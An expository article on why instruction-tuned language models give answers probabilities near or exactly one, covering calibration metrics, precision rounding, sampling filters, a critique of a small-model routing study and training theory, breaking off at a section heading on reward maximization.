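# Extreme softmax confidence in instruction-tuned language models, and why confidence thresholds fail on it

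## How a language model's confidence is measured and used

A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Engineers have long used these probabilities as an easy-to-compute measure of confidence, on the assumption that an answer given 95% deserves more trust than one given 40%. Many systems show an answer when its probability passes some threshold, and otherwise withhold it or send the question to a person or a more expensive model.

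Instruction-tuned models, which include practically every chatbot, cause problems for this scheme. They often give their chosen answer a probability close to one whether it is right or wrong, and software sometimes rounds this to exactly one. How much harm this does depends on whether the probabilities are merely too high or also no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Treating these two failures as the same causes much confusion.

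### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive, and dividing by their sum makes the terms add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

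Two numbers summarize the result. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is simply the largest $p_i$. Token entropy measures how widely the probability spreads:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is zero bits when one token has all the probability, and two bits when four tokens share it equally.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train chat models, includes an example exam question about which theorem guarantees that a continuous function on a closed interval attains both a maximum and a minimum. The options are (A) the Mean Value Theorem, (B) the Intermediate Value Theorem, (C) the Extreme Value Theorem and (D) Rolle's Theorem. Suppose a model gives the four letters logits of 12, 13, 15 and 11 (invented numbers). Subtracting C's logit from each and exponentiating gives 0.050, 0.135, 1 and 0.018, which add up to 1.203. Dividing by that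 sum gives probabilities of 0.041 for A, 0.112 for B, 0.831 for C and 0.015 for D. The MSP is therefore 0.83, and the entropy is 0.86 bits out of a possible 2. The logit gap, the difference between the two highest logits, is 2, which makes C about 7.4 times as probable as B.

Multiplying every logit by five leaves C as the answer and keeps the options in the same order, but the gap becomes 10, the MSP rises to 0.99995 and the entropy falls to 0.0007 bits. Dividing the new logits by five brings the MSP back to 0.83. Temperature scaling uses this kind of division. An engineer uses questions with known answers to choose one constant, the temperature, and divides all logits by it before the softmax so that confidence comes closer to accuracy.

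### Reading a confidence from an answer

Confidence is easiest to measure on multiple-choice questions, where each answer is one letter and usually one token, but there are still two ways to do it. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax to the logits of the answer letters alone, as in the example above. The experiments in *I-CALM* (2026) instead used the probability of the chosen letter that OpenAI's API reported for GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model. That probability is computed over the whole vocabulary. The two methods can give very different values. If a chat model is about to write "The answer is C", most of its probability is on "The" and hardly any is on a letter, yet C may still get 0.99 among the four letters alone. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) includes a related score, the margin between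 the two largest probabilities, which is 0.72 in the theorem example.

Prompt format also affects how well the probability measures confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put the lettered options in the prompt, so the model only had to pick a label. They point out that without visible options, the model divides probability among phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability may reflect the choice of words rather than uncertainty about the answer.

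That problem is unavoidable with longer answers. The natural score for a sequence of tokens is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, call this the maximum sequence probability and, unhelpfully, also abbreviate it to MSP. It is a different quantity from the maximum softmax probability as soon as an answer has more than one token. Because the product shrinks with length, researchers often use a length-normalized version, which *LM-Polygraph* (2023) defines as

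$$\bar P = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{L}\log P\right)$$

for an answer of $L$ tokens with product $P$; this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Others average the token entropies, or take the single least probable token.

How a system combines token probabilities can determine whether an answer passes a confidence threshold. Suppose an answer has twenty tokens, nineteen with probability 0.999 and one, perhaps a date, with probability 0.5. The product is 0.49 and the minimum is 0.5, but the geometric mean is 0.965. A system that uses the geometric mean will accept the answer at a threshold of 0.9, even though the one token that carried the fact had a probability of only 0.5.

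Another approach is to ask the model a second question. Kadavath and colleagues gave the model the original question and a proposed answer, then offered two lettered options, "True" and "False". The probability on the "True" option is P(True). This method avoids the problem of phrasing, because the answer is fixed and the model judges only whether it is correct, but it requires an extra run of the model. In their tests of a 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was poorly calibrated and clustered near 50%. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, mostly on short-answer tasks.

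Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes in its output, such as "90%". It requires only the text, so it can be used with commercial services that hide the logits. The number still comes from a softmax. *ConfTuner* (2025), for example, describes a training method that works on the model's probability distribution over the tokens 0 to 100 at the position where the percentage goes. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers to one question, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups. Ten wordings of one fact therefore count as agreement.

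### How developers turn a base model into a chat model

Developers first pre-train the model by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting it to raise the probability of each token that comes next. Formally, they lower the sum of $-\log p$ over those tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a list of quiz questions would.

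Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but trains the model on requests paired with good responses. The loss usually counts only the response tokens.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) there is no longer a correct next token. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score how much people would like a response. Training then pushes the language model $\pi$ toward high-scoring responses $y$:

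$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward. The second term penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.

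Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. If the question asks for the sum of the primes below 20 and the program finds 77 in the response, the reward is 1. Code gets a reward if it passes tests. RLVR produced the reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and Lambert notes that many of their developers dropped the KL penalty. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe that Lambert helped to develop, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand RLVR prompts.

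Every stage after pre-training relies on a chat template, code that wraps each message in special marker tokens and labels it as system (standing instructions), user (the person) or assistant (the model). The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Researchers normally read an instruction-tuned model's probability for an answer such as "C" from the distribution right after that marker. With a reasoning model, the letter may come thousands of tokens later, and its probability is then conditional on everything the model wrote before it. A probability of 0.9999 may then mean only that the model's reasoning ended with "so the answer is C".

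### Calibration and ranking

Write $s$ for the confidence in an answer, and $c$ for its correctness, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level $t$, a share $t$ of the answers with confidence $t$ are right. Researchers usually measure the departure from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, and compare the accuracy of each bin with its mean confidence:

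$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. Some researchers use bins of equal width; Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so cubing every confidence doesn't change it.

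The Brier score combines the two. It is the mean of $(s-c)^2$, and lower is better. A constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on true-or-false questions. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far accuracy varies between answers with different confidence), plus the uncertainty inherent in the data. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) sets out these three parts.

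In practice, a confidence score can do well on calibration error but less well on AUROC. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), a probability-based score reached an AUROC of 0.841 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Agreement among sampled answers had low calibration error, but its AUROC peaked at around 0.79.

### Answering, abstaining and deferring

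Selective prediction means answering only when confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstaining otherwise. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : s_i \ge \tau,\ c_i = 0\}|}{|\{i : s_i \ge \tau\}|}$$

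Moving the threshold from high to low traces the risk–coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) averages the risk over all coverage levels. Ideally, the system accepts every right answer before any wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time would then have zero risk up to 70% coverage.

Deferral means passing low-confidence questions to a person or another system. Eusebi and colleagues give the example of clinical triage, where a useful confidence score helps set uncertain cases aside for a clinician. If the score is bad, a life-threatening case can wait behind a routine one. A cascade is a chain of models, starting with the cheapest, in which each model's low-confidence questions go to the next.

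Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 wrong. Its confidence is 0.999 on every right answer and 0.99 on every wrong one. The table compares it with two models that have the same accuracy but each use a single confidence for all their answers.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 if right, 0.99 if wrong | about 0.495 | 0.490 | 1 | 0.153 |
| 1.0 for every answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
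| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Judged by its ECE, the first model is a disaster. A threshold of 0.9 does nothing for it, since all 1,000 answers pass and half are wrong. But a threshold of 0.995 lets through exactly the 500 right answers, and anyone with a few dozen labelled questions could find it. Its AURC of 0.153 is the best possible for a model with this accuracy. The fault is in the scale, and relabelling the scale would cure it: map 0.999 to 1 and 0.99 to 0, and the ECE drops to zero while the order stays the same. This is why Rabanser and Papernot find that order-preserving recalibration leaves selective accuracy at any given coverage unchanged. (Temperature scaling can shuffle the order a little when there are more than two options, because the MSP depends on the gaps to all of them.)

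No threshold works for the second model, because any threshold up to 1.0 accepts every answer and any higher one accepts none. To reach 50% coverage, the system would have to pick among ties at random, and half of its picks would be wrong. The ECE rises only from about 0.495 to 0.5, and the Brier score changes hardly more, but the resolution falls from 0.25 to zero. Recalibration does not help. It turns the second model into the third, whose ECE is perfect but whose confidence is just as useless for deciding what to answer. Eusebi and colleagues prefer AURC to ECE because this can happen.

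The loss also affects deferral, in which a model passes some questions to a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model gets 90% of any batch of questions right, and there is only enough budget for it to answer half of the questions. If the first model defers using a threshold of 0.995, the stronger model receives the 500 questions that the first model got wrong, and the pair reaches 95% accuracy. When paired with the second model, it receives a random half of the questions, and accuracy is 70%.

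## What a probability of exactly one and an entropy of exactly zero mean

If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1.0, as in the deferral example, those scores can't help decide which questions to defer. But a softmax over finite logits never gives exactly 1.0. When that value appears in a results file, a program has either rounded a slightly lower probability or removed the competing tokens before computing it. The original logits may still distinguish less reliable answers from more reliable ones, so it is worth finding out what produced the 1.0 values before attributing the problem to the model.

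### The gap at which a probability rounds to one

Suppose only two tokens matter, and their logits differ by $d$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the larger exponential gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad 1-p = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

Since $e^d$ is finite, $1-p$ never reaches zero, but it shrinks quickly as $d$ grows. The other token has a probability of 12% when $d$ is 2, 0.7% when $d$ is 5, and 0.0045% when $d$ is 10.

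Computers store $p$ with a limited number of significant binary digits. Float32, long the default for this kind of calculation, has 24, and float16 has 11. Bfloat16, which developers use to save memory when running large models, has only 8, and the largest number below 1 that it can hold is 0.99609375. Any $p$ at or above 0.998046875, the midpoint between that number and 1, rounds to 1. So $p$ becomes 1.0 in bfloat16 once $1-p$ is 1/512 or less, which happens when $e^d$ is at least 511, or $d$ is at least about 6.24.

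| How the program handles $p$ | Gap at which $p$ becomes 1.0 | Chance left for the other token |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds it to bfloat16 | 6.2 | 1 in 512 |
| Rounds it to float16 | 8.3 | 1 in 4,096 |
| Prints it to four decimals | 9.9 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Calculates it in float32 | 16.6 | 1 in 17 million |
| Calculates it in float64 | 36.7 | 1 in 9 quadrillion |

In the float32 and float64 rows, the loss happens inside the softmax, when the program adds 1 and $e^{-d}$ before computing $p$. In float32, the sum rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-d}$ falls to $2^{-24}$, at a gap of 16.6. (Rounding the true value of $p$ to float32 would give 1 only at a gap of 17.3, but the program never has the true value.) A program that did the whole calculation in bfloat16, including the sum, would reach 1.0 even sooner, at a gap of 5.5.

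With a real vocabulary these gaps are minimums, because the probabilities of all the other tokens add up. If 100,000 tokens each had a logit 16.6 below the top token's, they would together hold 0.6% of the probability, and $p$ would be 0.994.

Rounding matters because gaps above these limits can still differ a lot. A gap of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to 1, and a gap of 12 means odds of about 163,000 to 1. In bfloat16 both probabilities round to 1.0, so no threshold can separate them.

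*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that between 65% and 94% of the token-probability scores from Llama-70B and GPT-4o mini were above 0.99, where many become identical when rounded to four decimals. Temperature scaling, with fitted temperatures of 1.9 to 6.8, spread the scores out without changing their order, so a system with exact scores and thresholds gained no coverage. With four-decimal scores and a fixed list of thresholds, scaling raised the share of questions that GPT-4o mini could answer at a 5% error rate from 0–5% to 63–75%, because rounding no longer hid the model's ranking of the answers.

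Scores close to one therefore pose a different problem from scores of exactly one. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) distinguishes the two in tests of models that give YES or NO verdicts on mathematical reasoning. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 68% to 96% of the YES probabilities were within 0.02 of zero or one. The probabilities in this band were not all identical, so a system that keeps the unrounded values can still rank the answers.

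One way to sort answers with probabilities near one is to spread out that end of the scale. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) replace each multiple-choice probability $p$ with $\log\frac{1}{1-p}$. For two options with a logit gap of $d$, this equals $\log(1+e^d)$, which is almost exactly $d$ once $d$ exceeds about 3. The method fails when $p$ has rounded to one, because the formula gives infinity. Zellinger and Thomson assign those answers the largest finite value in their training data, which leaves them tied.

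### Why an entropy of zero is harder to reach

The entropy is exactly zero only if every losing token contributes zero, and floating-point formats represent numbers near zero much more finely than numbers near one. At a gap of 16.6, float32 stores the winner's probability as 1.0, so the winner's entropy term is zero. But float32 can still represent the runner-up's probability of $6\times10^{-8}$, which contributes $24 \times 6\times10^{-8}$, or about 0.0000014 bits.

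The total stays above zero until the runner-up's probability underflows, or becomes so small that the format stores it as zero. Float32 holds numbers at full precision down to about $e^{-87}$ and at reduced precision down to about $e^{-104}$, though some hardware and software settings turn the reduced-precision numbers into zero. An exact zero therefore requires a gap of between 87 and 104, depending on those settings. A gap of 87 corresponds to odds of about $6\times10^{37}$ to 1. That would be extraordinary certainty about a trivia question, so truncation, rounding or low precision is nearly always the more likely explanation.

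Low precision only partly explains a probability of exactly one with an entropy of exactly zero. Bfloat16 covers about the same range of sizes as float32, so it can give a probability of exactly 1.0 with a positive entropy. At a logit gap of 6.24, for example, the runner-up still contributes 0.018 bits. Float16 has a much narrower range, and the runner-up's probability becomes zero at a gap of 17.3, or 9.7 if the hardware treats the smallest numbers as zero. A shortcut in the code can also produce zero entropy. If a program calculates the entropy of a yes-or-no choice from $p$ alone, using $1-p$ for the other option, the entropy becomes zero as soon as $p$ rounds to one.

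A printed entropy of zero implies much less than a stored zero, because printing rounds the value. With two tokens, the entropy prints as 0.000 bits once the logit gap reaches 10.4, where $p$ is 0.99997.

Very low entropy at a single token is also normal. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, answer questions from the AIME mathematics competition at a temperature of 1, and computed the entropy over the full vocabulary at each of more than a million tokens. About half the tokens, 50.64%, had an entropy below 0.01. The lowest values were mostly on tokens that finish a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression, where few continuations are plausible. But 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, so the average over all tokens was at least 0.13. An average near zero across a long answer would be much more surprising than a zero at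 one token.

Control tokens can lower such averages. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), which averages log-probabilities over the messages of AI agents, leaves out control tokens, such as the end-of-message marker, when their log-probability is exactly zero. The effect is largest for short answers. If a model writes "D" and then an end marker with zero entropy, averaging over both tokens halves the entropy of the answer.

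### Filters and masks that remove the competing tokens

Software for running language models usually alters the logits before it picks a token. It may divide them by a temperature, keep only the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k), or keep the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a set threshold (top-p). It gives the discarded tokens a logit of minus infinity, and hence a probability of exactly zero. The proof that $p$ stays below one requires finite logits, so it no longer applies.

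In the theorem question from earlier, the model gave answer C a probability of 0.83, and the entropy was 0.86 bits. A temperature of 0.7 raises C to 0.93. A top-p filter of 0.9 then removes the other three letters, because C alone makes up the required share. C now has a probability of exactly 1, and the entropy is exactly 0. Neither setting is unusual. Hugging Face's *用于生成的工具* ("Utilities for Generation"), a reference page for the widely used Transformers library, gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for top-p.

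That page also documents two outputs that are easy to mix up. The `scores` output contains the values after processing, and the `logits` output, added later, contains the values before it. The developer's note on the addition, transformers' *ENH*, gives the example of someone who asks a yes-or-no question and wants the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With top-p switched on, applying a softmax to `scores` gives probabilities that reflect the filter as well as the model.

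vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, returns raw log-probabilities by default in its current version, before any temperature or filter. A setting called `--logprobs-mode` switches to the processed values. The guide lists the raw default among the changes from the previous version, so the same script could produce different confidences before and after an upgrade.

Constrained decoding, which forces the output into a format such as valid JSON or a single letter, works by the same kind of masking. Hugging Face documents a basic form, a list of banned tokens. In its example with Whisper, a speech recognition model, one token has a score of minus infinity with the list active and 6.07 with it turned off. If a format allows only one token at some position, such as a closing bracket, masking gives that token a probability of one whatever the model's logits were. Confidence averaged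 over a JSON answer may therefore partly reflect punctuation that the format forced.

### Caps, small sets of options and repeated answers

Commercial services return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, usually up to 20, so anyone computing an entropy has to decide what to do about the missing probability. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns it to one extra token labelled "other". *HALT* (2026) rescales the 20 probabilities to sum to one, after finding that the top 20 held between 95% and 99.7% of the total across 12 models.

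*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) puts an upper limit on the error from the missing tail by assuming the worst case, in which the missing probability $Q$ is spread evenly over the $M$ tokens outside the list. The tail then contributes $Q\log_2(M/Q)$ bits. If 0.1% of the probability is missing and 100,000 tokens are outside the list, this comes to 0.027 bits, which is small compared with an ordinary entropy but larger than an entropy of 0.01 bits.

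The cap barely affects ranking. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) recomputed the entropy statistics of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, from the full vocabulary, which typically changed the AUROC by about 0.002. In *Auditing the Judge*, the biggest change from a cap of 20 or 40 was 0.00009. Twenty tokens are also enough to keep the entropy above zero, as long as nothing has filtered them first.

A probability of one can mislead when the calculation keeps only two or three options. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how well models label moral values in text, computes a confidence for labels of 0 or 1. It looks for the opposite label among the 20 most likely tokens and rescales the two labels' probabilities to add up to one. If the opposite label is missing, the chosen label gets 1.0. This convention is sensible, but the 1.0 means only that the opposite label was not in the top 20.

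Some probabilities of exactly one come directly from the service that runs the model. Zellinger and Thomson found that GPT-4o mini returned a probability of exactly one on 45.7% of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Llama 3.1 405B did so on 0.1%. They suggest quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, as a possible cause, but they did not test it. We also can't tell from this comparison whether the model or the service is responsible, because the GPT models ran on OpenAI's own service and all the others ran on Fireworks.

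In their tests, Qwen2.5 72B ran on Fireworks throughout, and on two of the benchmarks its confidence came from the same follow-up question, which asked whether its proposed answer was true. It returned exact certainty on 79.4% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but on only 0.6% of those from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A service that turned every probability into one would not produce that contrast. More likely, the model's logit gaps were much larger on the mathematics, and some limit on precision then rounded the probabilities to one.

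An entropy of zero can also come from counting answers, without using logits. If five samples have the same meaning, their semantic entropy is exactly zero, but this is weak evidence of certainty. A model that gives its most likely answer with probability 0.8 will give that answer five times in a row about a third of the time, and even at 0.55 this happens 5% of the time. A zero computed from identical replies to an opinion question is weak evidence for the same reason.

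### A study of small models with near-zero entropy

These causes are hard to tell apart from a published table. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested four small models, ranging from SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters to Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with a billion each. Mudgal paired them with larger "expert" models in seven combinations and ran each pair on five sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. He reports that the small model's mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of the 35 cases, for both right and wrong answers, though his table, rounded to three decimals, seems to show 33. He concludes that token entropy is "blind" in models of this size.

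The count overstates the evidence somewhat, because the larger model doesn't affect the small model's entropy. Qwen2.5-0.5B appears in three of the seven pairs and SmolLM2 in two, which leaves 20 distinct combinations of small model and dataset. Each run has 20 to 50 questions.

Mudgal's own example raises a bigger doubt. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered a question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits. The correct answer was B. Five further samples then came out as D, A, B, D and C. Mudgal puts the probability of each token in these short answers above 0.999. If D really had a probability of 0.999, the chance of at least three other answers in five draws would be about

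$$\binom{5}{3} \times 0.001^3 \approx 10^{-8}$$

or 1 in 100 million. He presumably picked a striking example, but the whole study contains at most 1,750 questions, and searching through all of them would raise the chance only to about 1 in 57,000. The example is not a lone oddity, either. He lists others in which the token entropy was 0.000 and the samples disagreed.

Averaging over tokens cannot explain the reported entropy of zero. If the five samples reflect the model's real probabilities, the letter had an entropy of about 1.9 bits. Bringing the mean below 0.0005 would take almost 4,000 other tokens with zero entropy, but Mudgal capped answers at 128 tokens. So the entropy and the samples almost certainly came from different distributions.

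Filtered scores are one possible explanation. Mudgal used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95, and he does not state whether he computed the entropy before or after applying them. If he computed it afterwards, with the temperature applied first, then in any two-way choice an option with an original probability of 0.89 or more would end up with a probability of exactly one. But a filter that left only "D" would also have made all five samples "D", so this explanation works only if the first answer and the samples ran under different settings. The first answer could have used a temperature at or near zero, for example, but Mudgal gives one configuration for all his experiments. Quantization would not explain the values, since he ran the models without it. A bug or a different prompt for the samples would also fit, and the paper does not give enough information to settle the question.

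Gemma 3's samples, by contrast, mostly agreed with each other even when they were wrong, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 65%. The repeated answers are consistent with its low token entropy, so real saturation is a reasonable interpretation.

Mudgal's remedy was to compute the semantic entropy of five sampled answers, which measures how much they disagree, and send the question to the larger model when the entropy exceeded a threshold. Pairing SmolLM2 with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini worked best. It raised accuracy from 15% to 65% on both ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, two sets of school science questions, and by an average of 26 points across the five datasets. Pairing SmolLM2 with its 1.7-billion-parameter version raised average accuracy by 3 points, and the Gemma pair lowered it by 3.

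These gains do not show how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers. Mudgal compares routing only with using the small model alone, and does not report the larger model's accuracy on all the questions or the accuracy from routing the same number of questions at random. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the system sent 80% of questions to Phi-3.5-mini, and accuracy rose from 20% to 65%. Random routing at that rate would do equally well if Phi-3.5-mini got 76% right. The thresholds are also unreliable, because Mudgal set each one to the mean entropy of the correct answers among 15 calibration questions, and a model that is right 15% of the time gets only about two of the 15 right.

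The accuracy figures are also noisy. SmolLM2 on its own scored 70% on WinoGrande in one pairing and 40% in the other. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing should get about half of them right, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored between 5% and 8% and Llama 3.2 scored zero. The most likely reason is that the program often failed to find an answer in the text. One of the yes-or-no examples has a semantic entropy of 1.371 bits, which five samples can produce only by splitting into three groups. The third group was presumably neither yes nor no, so part of the measured uncertainty may come from formatting.

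The study is good evidence that repeated samples can disagree while a program reports zero entropy, but much weaker evidence that the small models' own logits carried no information about their uncertainty.

### How to trace an exact one or zero

Anyone who finds a column of ones or zeros can usually trace it by making a few checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Find out what the number was computed from. A zero from five matching answers is a count, and no change to the number format will affect it. If the number comes from token probabilities, check which tokens it covers, and whether an average includes control tokens or forced punctuation.

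2. Get the values from before any processing. In Transformers this means `logits` and not `scores`, and in vLLM the raw mode. If only processed values are available, set the temperature to 1 and turn off top-k, top-p and any format constraint. If the ones disappear, the filter made them.

3. Look at the runner-up. Its log-probability survives when the winner's probability rounds to one, because it is close to $-d$, an ordinary number that any format can hold. Two answers may both show a log-probability of 0.0 for the winner while the runners-up have $-17$ and $-30$. With a commercial service, this means requesting at least two tokens per position. If the runner-up is missing or has minus infinity, something removed it.

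4. Check the precision of the logits themselves. Bfloat16 can store numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125, so gaps between logits of that size also come in steps, and some ties will remain even in the raw values.

5. Draw 20 or more answers with the filters off and the temperature at 1, and compare them with the reported probability. At a true probability of 0.999, all 20 will agree 98% of the time. Frequent disagreement means that the number does not describe the distribution the answers came from.

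6. Use a set of questions with known answers to compute the AUROC of the raw gap. If it is well above that of the rounded probability, the software was discarding a useful ranking, and keeping the gap will restore it. If it is near 0.5, the gap doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and extra decimal places won't help.

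## Theoretical reasons why further training sharpens the distribution

If a probability close to one isn't caused by a software error, it comes from the model's own logits, and the cause must lie in training. The stages of training treat uncertainty differently. For example, a model might face many two-option questions that it has not learned to tell apart, with answer A right on 60% of them and answer B on 40%. A calibrated model would give A a probability of 0.6 on every question.

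### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Pre-training charges the model $-\log p$ for each token that actually came next. If the model gives A the probability $p$ on every question in the set, its average loss (in natural logarithms) is

$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative is zero at $p = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.673. The loss is 0.98 at $p = 0.9$ and 1.85 at $p = 0.99$, and it rises without limit as $p$ approaches one because the loss on each wrong answer does. A strictly proper scoring rule is a loss that only the true frequencies minimize. Cross-entropy is one because it equals the entropy of the true frequencies $q$, which training can't change, plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise.

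This argument covers a single token. It doesn't obviously extend to whole answers, which can express one fact in many wordings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a theory of why it often does. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If a model is right only 60% of the time when this confidence is 70%, it could lower its test loss by shifting some probability away from the largest group in those cases. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if no adjustment of this kind would lower the test loss, the model is perfectly calibrated.

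The rest of their argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. They assume that pre-training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. They then argue that the adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide among meanings, even if it can't predict which meaning is correct. The theory therefore predicts calibration when the developers trained with cross-entropy, the questions resemble the training data, and the model can predict its own spread of answers before writing the first token. TruthfulQA probably fails the second condition because its questions target common misconceptions. Problems that need several steps of written reasoning often fail the third.

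The evidence fits the theory fairly well. Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were well calibrated on nearly all the tests with one-phrase or one-sentence answers, and size made little difference. Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the third condition directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers to school mathematics problems. Calibration was poor where the add-on predicted badly, mostly when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

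The theory applies only to the loss on new text, which can be high even when the loss on the training text is low. Developers of base models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often care only about the error rate and keep training while the held-out loss gets worse. Nakkiran and colleagues give this as the reason some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.

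### Fine-tuning on one answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining but usually supplies only one response per prompt. If a training prompt always comes with answer A, the frequency of A for that exact prompt is 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the model's probability for A approaches one.

The logit gap $d$ between A and B shows how fast this happens. Since $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, and its slope is

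$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}} = 1-p$$

Gradient descent therefore widens the gap at a rate proportional to $1-p$, the probability still missing. Measure training time $t$ so that the rate is exactly $1-p$, and start from a gap of zero. Then

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{d}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad d + e^{d} = t + 1$$

For large $t$ the gap is close to $\ln t$, so it keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3. A gap of 5 takes 152 units of training, a gap of 10 takes about 22,000, and the gap of 16.6 at which a float32 softmax returns exactly 1.0 takes almost 17 million.

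Taken literally, this means that fine-tuning should easily produce probabilities like 0.99 but hardly ever probabilities of exactly 1. Real training can sharpen the distribution faster, partly because Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so updates need not shrink along with the gradients. The weights are also shared across prompts, so training on thousands of others can widen the gap on this one. However, developers normally limit the sharpening by lowering the learning rate over time and stopping after a few passes through the data.

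The gap stops growing at a finite value if the training data gives different answers to the same prompt. If the answer is A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, the slope becomes $0.6 - p$, and the gap settles at $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. Kadavath and colleagues used this effect to train a model to predict whether it could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data, so the loss was lowest when the model gave "I know" a probability of two thirds.

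Different prompts with different answers can also keep the model from becoming near-certain, as long as it can't tell them apart. On the first pass through the data, this is roughly true of questions whose answers the model hasn't learned. If 60% of them have answer A and 40% have answer B, the model can do no better than predict 60/40 for each. On later passes it can memorize which question goes with which answer, and near-certainty on both then lowers the training loss. Fine-tuning should therefore cause the most overconfidence when it makes many passes over a small dataset, and little when it makes a single pass over varied data. A rising held-out loss should be a sign of the problem.

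### Maximizing a reward

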